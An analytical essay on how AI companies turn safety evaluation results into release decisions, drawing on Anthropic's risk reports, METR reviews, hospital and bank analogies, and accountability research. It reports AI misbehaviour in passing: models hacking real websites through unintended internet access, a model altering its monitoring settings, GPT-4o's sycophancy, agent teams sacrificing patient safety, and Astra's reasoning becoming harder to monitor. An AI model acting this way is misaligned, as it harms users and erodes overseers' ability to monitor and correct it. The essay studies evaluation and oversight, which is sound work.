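The fourth method is a written argument, in which staff explain why the results do or don't add up to an acceptable risk. They might point out that when the model changed its monitoring settings, the test had given it permission to do so, so it broke no rule. If that is true, the argument is better than any formula, because no formula would have accounted for this. But a team eager to release the model has a strong motive to find such an explanation.

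To compare error rates, suppose that each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time and misses a real danger 5% of the time, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Method | Verdict on this model | Chance of a false alarm on a harmless model | Chance of catching one real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Release | 0.01% | 1.4% |
| Any breach | Stop | 23% | 96% |
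| Fixed table with a second test | Test again | 1.2% | 90% |
| Written argument | Depends on the explanation | Unknown | Unknown |

The average almost never raises a false alarm because independent errors tend to cancel out. But if only one danger is real, the four harmless results keep the average well below the threshold. If all five tests measured the same danger, the average would catch it more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging is therefore a good way to combine results only when they measure the same danger.

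### Evidence from hospitals and banks

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) rates hospitals from one to five stars based on dozens of measures in groups such as mortality and safety. When CMS introduced the ratings in 2016, it used a statistical model to set the weights within each group, so nobody at CMS decided how much each kind of complication should count. The model assumed that the measures in a group all reflected one hidden quality, and gave the most weight to those that seemed to track it best.

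At first, a composite of several complications dominated the safety group. When CMS prepared an update for July 2018, the model shifted most of the weight to complications after hip and knee replacements. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would fall from five stars to three. Such a shift can lower a hospital's score even if its care stays the same. For example, a hospital that scores 80 on one measure and 40 on another would get 76 with weights of 90% and 10%, but 44 if the weights were reversed.

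CMS postponed the update, and in 2021 it switched to simple averages within each group. A simple average can still hide a bad result, but a hospital can check the calculation and knows in advance how much each measure will count.

Bank regulators use both a simple and a complex measure to check that banks have enough capital, which is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. The complex one, the risk-weighted ratio, first multiplies each asset by an estimate of its risk. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets. The first has $4 billion of capital and an average risk weight of 25%, so its leverage ratio is 4% and its risk-weighted ratio is 16%. The second has $6 billion of capital and an average risk weight of 60%, so its ratios are 6% and 10%. The first bank looks stronger on the risk-weighted ratio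 but weaker on the leverage ratio.

*The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, tested both measures on about 100 large banks as they stood just before the 2008 financial crisis. The leverage ratio distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not do so reliably. One explanation is that the risk weights were most wrong for the assets that caused the crisis.

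Later work supports part of this. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman and colleagues, 2014) found that simple indicators often predicted bank failure better than complex ones. Short decision trees, which ask a few yes-or-no questions in order, did about as well as standard statistical models. But *The More the Merrier?* (Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) found that combining simple measures worked better than relying on one. When the aim was to catch a high share of the banks that failed, using the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding together gave fewer false alarms than using any of the three alone, and each threshold could be less strict.

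These studies suggest using a few separate thresholds instead of one elaborate score. They look back at one crisis, though, and a bank that knows its regulator watches only the leverage ratio has a reason to buy riskier assets. The case for separate thresholds may be stronger in AI, where there is no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a score's weights. Without that record, a statistical model could learn only which scores tend to rise together, not which danger would do the most harm.

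### Why Anthropic moved away from preset levels

Anthropic's policy began in 2023 as a set of commitments to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. When it introduced version 3 in February 2026, Anthropic said it had found preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

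The company added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for that. A threshold can therefore work well as a trigger for a company's own precautions without giving others convincing evidence.

Besides ambiguity, Anthropic's reasons for the change included slow government action and higher-level safeguards that it might be unable to put in place alone. In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe another problem, which Anthropic itself had raised. A higher level would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. A fixed table has the same weakness if the people who read the results also pay for the response.

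Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because it dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable. They became more positive after studying it, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors took fewer precautions. Their main remaining complaint is that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

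The move towards written arguments had started earlier. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because preset tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. That makes sense when tests go out of date within months, but outsiders no longer know beforehand which result would count against the company.

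### What the risk reports changed

A system card can present five results and leave readers to judge the overall risk. In a risk report, Anthropic must also explain how a model's abilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards fit together, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic defends a decision partly because other companies' models are just as risky, it must describe that comparison. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally.

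The section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning towards a harmful goal without showing it. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat.

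This structure lets a critic identify which claims to examine. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts Claim 1 for now but rejects Claim 7, arguing that ruling out eight specific pathways to disaster doesn't rule out the others. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. If the conclusion depends on a claim that is 90% likely to be true, the conclusion is at most 90% likely, however confident we are in the other seven claims.

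Mowshowitz also found evidence against one step in Anthropic's argument, the claim that its monitoring would probably reveal models behaving badly on a large scale. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company discovered this only in a later review. This doesn't prove that the overall risk is high, but it is a good reason to give that step less weight. Nobody could have raised this objection to an average score of 70, because an average doesn't show the separate steps of an argument.

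The argument's conclusion is harder to interpret. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, and decided that February's rating should have been "low" too. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", but notes that the three ratings don't seem to have strict definitions. Two people could therefore agree on every claim and still choose different ratings, or choose the same rating even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten.

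Outside reviewers have also tested the method. The February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

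A composite score would probably have hidden both the small sample and the miscounted answer. METR found them because it had the argument and additional private material, and its staff had experience with similar surveys. A reader with only the public report might have noticed the small sample but could hardly have found the miscount.

### A single index of capability

Anthropic also uses a composite. Its capability index is an internal version of one from the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic changed its wording in April 2026 to avoid confusion between the two. Like many school examinations, the index uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model at the same time. In a common version, a model with ability C has this expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D:

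expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a is 0.1 and the difficulty D is 150. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 73%, and one with 180 should score 95%. A fitting program finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the scores. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they took overlap enough to link their scores.

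This is much better than averaging raw percentages, because a gain on a hard benchmark can count for more than the same gain on an easy one. But it needs hard benchmarks, because when a model scores near the maximum, a small error in its score becomes a large error in its estimated ability. In the example, raising a model's ability from 180 to 190 raises its expected score only from 95% to 98%. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that most of the benchmarks were below that model's level.

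Anthropic uses the index to judge whether AI progress has accelerated. It fits one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then compares their slopes. Depending on the date, the April figures showed progress 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast as before. The summary lists four reasons why Anthropic concluded that AI was not responsible:

- Staff could trace the gains to human research.
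- The index reflected the effects of earlier models, not of Mythos Preview.
- A roughly fourfold rise in staff productivity does not make progress four times as fast.
- Early reports of large contributions by AI did not hold up when staff investigated them.

The date at which an analyst divides the period can determine whether a company has crossed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the average rate of progress, and an index rises by 10, 10, 14 and 24 points in four successive years. If the analyst divides the period after the second year, average progress goes from 10 points a year to 19, or 1.9 times as fast, which is below the threshold. Dividing it after the third year gives 11.3 and 24, or 2.1 times, which is above it.

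### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two conditions, and there is little dispute about the first, that AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost. METR thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic also tests whether models can diagnose problems its staff once solved. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8% in August, according to Mowshowitz, and the company thinks a full substitute for its staff would score about 85%.

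The dispute is about the second condition, which requires that the pace of progress has doubled and that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. That version's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

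METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining the question at Anthropic. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fit a sudden jump when the first Mythos model arrived, followed by a smaller acceleration.

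| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump followed by faster growth | 1.63, plus the jump |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

All five rows are compatible with a large acceleration, but they do not show whether the pace has doubled. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would favour Anthropic's position.

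METR's 1.9 is an estimate of the pace of progress, so the difference between that pace and researchers' productivity does not settle the matter in Anthropic's favour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the figure to estimate productivity. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so if better methods alone doubled its pace, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work about four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

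The same reasoning makes Anthropic's position in April look sensible. A fourfold gain in productivity would make methods improve twice as fast. If methods and computing power normally contribute equally, overall progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast. Staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times, which would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast before any allowance for harder ideas. But METR has found that people answer such questions poorly, so these reports are weak evidence that the pace of progress has doubled.

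Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low but that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

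METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which easily meets Anthropic's requirement that automation could plausibly be a substantial cause. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still faster progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. The only strong reason left for saying no is the size of the acceleration, and the best estimate of that is within about 5% of the threshold.

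Asking whether Mythos 5.2 crossed this threshold is also slightly odd. The 1.9 describes a trend across many of Anthropic's models, and one model's index score can't show how fast the company is progressing. A release decision may therefore be the wrong time to make the judgement, because the trend will continue whether or not Anthropic sells the model.

### Vibes, and a missing rule about uncertainty

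Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 and objects more broadly that these marginal assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". Staff collect data, the numbers go up a little, and the company decides whether they have gone up enough. He adds that most of these decisions are good. Mowshowitz (2026) had already written in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a doubling seemed to be "what has been obviously happening", so METR's report confirmed his existing opinion.

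The objection is convincing for biology, where Anthropic has given no number that would change its mind. It needs some adjustment for automated research, where the company did give a number and people still disagree. That threshold also needs a rule for results whose margin of error includes it.

| Rule | Result for an estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
|---|---|
| Act if the whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed |
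| Act if the central estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| Act if a doubling is within the interval | Crossed |

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company determines that one of the conditions holds. This resembles the first two rules more than the third. But Anthropic describes a doubling as a possible early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived. An early warning should come before anyone is certain, so the third rule fits that purpose best. It is also closer to what Anthropic did in biology, and to OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra while it still could not rule out the Critical level. Under that rule, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

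A reasonable objection to the third rule is that, with an interval this wide, it would trigger an alarm even at a central estimate of about 1.5, and a company that keeps raising alarms may stop taking them seriously. The objection would be stronger if an alarm halted all research. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to its published safety goals and, if it redacts important parts of a risk report, to an outside review. It would have to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it was clearly ahead of its competitors.

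Changes to the thresholds make the judgement harder to follow. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version covers cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 index points a year to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall trend is unchanged and might stay that way.

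In May, the company also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make such weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reports that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new definition. The narrower wording may describe the gravest danger better. But a model that might have crossed the old threshold doesn't cross the new one, and a reader who compares only the verdicts wouldn't know that the threshold had changed.

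Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change or work around a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold. That may lead to sensible decisions while the people in charge have good judgement, but it gives outsiders little protection if they don't.

### What a reader needs in order to disagree

A reader can dispute an average only if the company publishes each result and its weight, and even then the argument tends to be about the weights. The any-breach rule is easy to check because one published result above a published threshold is enough to trigger it. With a fixed table, a reader can also check whether the company did what it had promised, even without being an expert on the danger.

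A written argument allows the widest range of objections, including some that the designer of a table could not anticipate, but it also depends most on access to evidence. Cotra and Mowshowitz had to argue about the doubling largely from one index, because Anthropic had redacted most of the rest to avoid helping its competitors. METR saw much more and could tell the public that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", but it could not show readers most of its reasons.

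The terms of a review also matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers would have more reason to trust a review that the company had no power to stop.

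For most release decisions, a fixed table backed by a written argument is probably the best choice. The table sets which results require another test, a delay or an outside review. In the written argument, staff must explain what the results mean and justify any departure from the table. Averages and indices are useful for tracking one quantity over time, but they should not cancel out a breach.

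Anthropic could make its next judgement on automated research much easier to contest by publishing, before the next index score arrives, the dates it will compare, the models it will include, and what it will do if the interval contains a doubling. The document would fit on one page and reveal nothing useful to a competitor.

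## Who answers when many metrics and many bodies are involved

A company can publish in advance how it will treat an uncertain result and still not say who has to act on it. At the invented company, an engineer runs the security exercises, a contractor builds the filter, an advisory group reviews both and the chief executive signs off on the release. If the model then helps someone break into a hospital's systems, each of them can truthfully say somebody else could have stopped it. More metrics can make this worse, because each tends to add another person who contributed a little to the decision.

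### Many hands

Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The usual solutions are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame the whole group, but Thompson argued that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

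People can answer each of these tests with a different excuse. The engineer might say that the release would have gone ahead anyway, and the chief executive might say that nobody mentioned the leaked solutions. A metric weakens the chief executive's excuse, because someone who received a figure can't easily claim ignorance. But if the company sends the figure to ten people, excuses like the engineer's become stronger, because each person can say that the other nine had it too.

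When many people contribute to a failure, the next one also becomes harder to prevent. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes this problem of "many hands" as an obstacle to investigating and correcting what went wrong. An organisation that can't work out who should have acted differently may respond with a new metric for everyone, which involves even more people.

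### Overseers who want different things

The number of overseers can grow too. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell studied ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and described what he called "multiple accountabilities disorder". An organisation that tries to meet conflicting expectations alternates between following its superiors' orders and its customers' wishes, and ends up disappointing both. An AI company could do this with its filter by tightening it after an incident and loosening it when customers complain about refusals.

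Conflict between overseers' demands seems to matter more than the number of overseers. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, gave 270 Dutch regulators realistic scenarios that varied both. Both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help or procrastinate, but conflicting demands had the stronger effect. An AI company might therefore cope better with five regulators who want the same report than with two who disagree about what counts as safe.

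Some organisations may welcome more overseers. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens, 2011) cites the political scientist Robert Keohane's suggestion that a clever organisation can escape control by answering to more people. It can then appeal to whichever overseer is most sympathetic. A company with four outside evaluators could do the same by quoting the one with the most favourable assessment.

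### The case for overlap

Schillemans and Bovens nevertheless defend overlapping oversight. They draw on an old argument from engineering and public administration that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts if they fail independently. If one overseer misses a problem, another may catch it. Overseers who ask for similar information from different angles can also get more of it from a reluctant organisation.

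One study drew on about 90 interviews to examine five Dutch public agencies that answered to both a ministry and a supervisory board. The extra oversight was fairly cheap, since a board's fees came to about €100,000 a year and the boards mostly used documents that the agencies had already prepared. But it took up senior managers' time, and one board secretary complained that staff saw some documents three times.

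Ministry officials valued the boards as an early warning system. The boards also raised different issues than the minister did. When cattle and wild horses died in a nature reserve that parliament wanted free of human intervention, the minister demanded an explanation for the deaths, while the board accepted the policy and pressed the State Forest Authority to explain it better to the public. A single overseer might have raised only one of these issues.

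The study gives less reason to think the boards would stop a serious mistake. They usually worked from the agency's own plans and took its side against the ministry. Almost everyone called them influential but struggled to give convincing examples. In every conflict the researchers found between a board and a ministry, the ministry won. One board formally approved a risky investment that it had clearly opposed.

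Schillemans and Bovens think the harm from overlap was mild partly because everyone knew the ministry ranked above the board. The regulators, outside evaluators and graders of AI companies have no such ranking, so overlap may do more harm there than it did in the Dutch case.

The argument for overlap also depends on someone acting once a problem is noticed. Suppose five overseers each have a 50% chance of noticing a danger, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices it is 97%. But if each expects the others to deal with it, and so acts on only one in ten of the dangers they notice, the chance that anyone acts is just 23%. If all five had to report to one named person who acted on nine in ten of the dangers reported, the chance would be 87%. A single overseer who noticed half of all dangers and acted on 90% of those would have a 45% chance of acting, which is still better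 than the original five.

### Mid Staffordshire: the alarms had many readers

Between 2005 and 2008, patients at Stafford Hospital in England suffered appalling care. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) found that many bodies could have detected this. The regional health authority and the Department of Health had scrutinised the trust that ran the hospital. One regulator, Monitor, had assessed it for foundation status, which gives a trust more independence, and another, the Healthcare Commission, had found it largely compliant with its standards. The NHS Litigation Authority had rated its risk management. None of these bodies grasped how bad the care was, and the poor care came to light mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

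One important warning was the hospital's standardised mortality ratio, on which 100 means as many deaths as expected. A hospital with 600 deaths where statisticians expected 500 would score 120. In April 2006, the trust had bought a tool for monitoring such figures. From April 2007, a research unit at Imperial College London also sent hospitals monthly alerts about diagnoses and procedures with unusually many deaths. It sent an alert only if the chance of a false alarm was below 0.1%.

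| Body | Role | When it began to receive the monthly alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Ran the hospital | From April 2007 |
| Healthcare Commission | Regulated quality | Received copies from the unit |
| Regional health authority | Managed NHS performance in the region | About February or March 2008 |
| Monitor | Regulated foundation trusts | About February or March 2008 |
| Primary care trust | Bought care for local people | Apparently later, from the Healthcare Commission's successor |

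A high ratio can't prove that care is poor, because the hospital may have recorded its patients' illnesses badly, which would make the expected number of deaths too low. Roger Taylor, a co-founder of the company that sold the monitoring tool, told the inquiry that a hospital should ask both how good the measure is and what is happening on the wards. The trust, the regional authority, the primary care trust and the Department of Health became absorbed in the first question. They assumed without good reason that the data were at fault, and gave too little thought to whether patients were dying because of poor care.

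The choice of metrics did more damage than their number, because the trust's board concentrated on waiting-time targets, its finances and its application for foundation status, while the standards it had to meet didn't focus on what happened to patients. There is little sign that too many metrics caused this failure, and Francis wanted more measures of the quality of care.

No one was required to act, which explains much of the rest. The causes Francis lists include poor communication between agencies and their assumption that monitoring or intervening was someone else's job. An earlier inquiry, into children's heart surgery in Bristol, had also found it unclear who was responsible for monitoring results.

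But this case suggests that naming one responsible body isn't enough. Everyone knew that the board was responsible for the hospital, and Francis blames it first. The NHS lacked somebody who had to step in when the board explained away an alarm. A rule could have required a named official outside the trust to have doctors read a sample of the dead patients' records within a month of any such explanation. This would have taken little effort compared with years of argument about the statistics.

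The inquiry studied, with hindsight, one hospital where the alarms turned out to matter. It doesn't establish how often similar alarms revealed no problem, which is another reason to require a quick look at the records before any more drastic step.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI had a milder failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

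OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model's automated test results, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing.

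OpenAI had to choose between favourable scores and its testers' vague doubts. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In its review, OpenAI wrote that "we" decided, without naming the person or committee that weighed the doubts against the scores.

The two favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests also relied on such ratings, along with users' preferences and usage. If people like flattery, both the training and the tests will favour it. The expert testers were the only check described in the review that didn't depend on a fixed score or on pleasing ordinary users.

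The main fault here was the choice of metrics. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems. One more metric would probably have helped. OpenAI used some of its existing metrics, such as those for deception and hallucination (making things up), mostly to track progress, not to block releases.

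A named decision-maker might still have released the update. The testers' complaint was mild, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about models that turn out to be fine. A rule about disagreement would have been more useful, such as delaying an update for a few days to find out why if two or more expert testers feel uneasy.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. Most importantly, it promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to block the launch over behavioural problems, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Testers' doubts could then affect the launch decision. In its review, OpenAI didn't specify who must give the approval, so a future tester might still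 not know whom to convince.

### A safety lead among AI agents

Both cases suggest that it helps to give someone the job of acting on a warning, but neither can test the idea. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AI agents by comparing a single agent with a team of nine, in which one agent managed the project and eight wrote the code. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's models, using the same model for every agent in a team.

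In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. With 28 cases among the 100 test patients, no program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. Keeping to the budget meant treating at most 14 patients, and so missing at least half the cases.

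Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's catch rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of a team on a different task.

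Srinivasan and colleagues then tested ways to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work either, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. The most effective approach was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Having a safety lead without the document worked well with three of the models but unevenly with the other two.

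To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Extra cases left after accounting for the three behaviours |
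|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

Most of the advantage of using a single agent or a safety lead disappears in the last column. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, in which ordinary teams did worse because each agent left testing and fixing to the others. The document seems to have worked differently, perhaps by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

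The explanation is less certain than the improvement. The three behaviours explained the gap much less clearly on the news task. The AI that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its findings, though it had to support each one with a quotation. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models.

The results are even weaker evidence about people. An AI agent told to put safety first has no salary, career or friendships at stake, and nobody in the experiment pressed the safety lead to give way. A human safety lead may have to delay a product that colleagues have worked on for a year. People also bring years of habits and loyalties to a job, whereas these agents started each run afresh. The agents may have ignored problems outside their own part partly because developers train them to follow instructions closely, and people may ignore such problems for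 other reasons.

Still, the experiment suggests that it is worth trying to give one person both the duty and the power to fix problems. Giving one agent both often worked, while telling all the agents that they were responsible failed, as did sending concerns to a busy manager. The result applies more directly to AI companies that use teams of agents to run their safety tests. They could easily name a lead agent and check whether it catches more faults.

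### Who approves a decision at the three companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes an exception in version 3.1 of the company's policy. If the argument in a risk report depends heavily on a comparison with other companies' models, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The extra approval is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to make that argument.

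The trust gained other powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic, it can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These powers help keep the trust informed, but they don't let it stop a release. Outside reviewers can't stop one either, though they can criticise a report, and Anthropic's policy provides for publishing their comments.

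Anthropic has also given its staff more ways to report possible violations of the policy, including a way to ask about one informally. The informal option could matter as much as the formal approvals, because an engineer who feels that something is slightly off, as the testers of GPT-4o did, may not be ready to accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

OpenAI's leadership has the final say and may accept any risk that the Safety Advisory Group thinks remains after safeguards. Google DeepMind leaves the same choice to an "appropriate governance function", which it does not identify.

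Thompson's criticisms apply to all three. Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to holding the people at the top responsible, so critics of its decision on Mythos 5.2 and automated research know who has to answer for it. Few other developers name a risk officer. But the two officials depend on results that others select and summarise. OpenAI's "leadership" is closer to collective responsibility, and an outsider can't tell from the word alone whether one person decided or several. Google's wording is the least informative of the three.

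Samadi argues that such frameworks are still valuable because they turn a private judgement into a visible decision that others can review. That seems right, and it is a real advance on a company just announcing that its model is safe. But the frameworks are clearest about who signs off at the end. Stafford Hospital's board also had clear responsibility, and the problem there was what happened to warnings on their way to the board.

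A company could fix this without changing who makes the final decision. For each metric that can trigger an action, it could name one person who must respond, a deadline, and a second person who takes over if the first explains the result away. The 17 thresholds at these three companies would require 34 assignments. One person could hold several, but two people should never share the first role for the same metric. The second person should preferably not report to whoever wants the release.

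### Value judgements that look technical

It is harder to hold someone responsible for a decision when nobody recognises it as a decision. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies' safety documents contain dozens of value judgements that readers are likely to mistake for technical details. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from AI companies, run its own evaluations and request corrections, but the companies still largely decide which of their choices to explain.

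Martino Lena's clearest example comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a task in a capability test, nobody can tell whether it could have completed the task. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes. This risks overstating what the model can do, but counting them as failures would risk missing a dangerous ability that someone could unlock by getting around the refusal.

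The choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the invented company's next model solves 30 of the 50 security exercises, refuses 12 and fails 8.

| How the company counts refusals | Score | Above the 70% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 60% | No |
| As successes | 84% | Yes |
| Leaves them out | 79% | Yes |

More testing with the same refusals would not settle which row is right, because the answer depends partly on which mistake the company would rather make. Martino Lena acknowledges that OpenAI's choice is defensible and that the company discloses it to some extent. For a test of dangerous abilities, it is probably the right choice. The complaint is that OpenAI does not identify it as a choice in the card.

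The same card reports an example with a larger risk, which is that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. With better science, researchers could measure how much harder monitoring has become, but that measurement alone couldn't determine how much loss is acceptable.

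Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public, categorised list of the steps at which companies have to make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each company would state what it decided at each step and on what principles. The Office could then compare companies, notice which ones regularly differ from the rest, and challenge their reasons, without prescribing the answers. Martino Lena argues that without something like this, outsiders have little to object to and no basis for assigning responsibility when something goes wrong.

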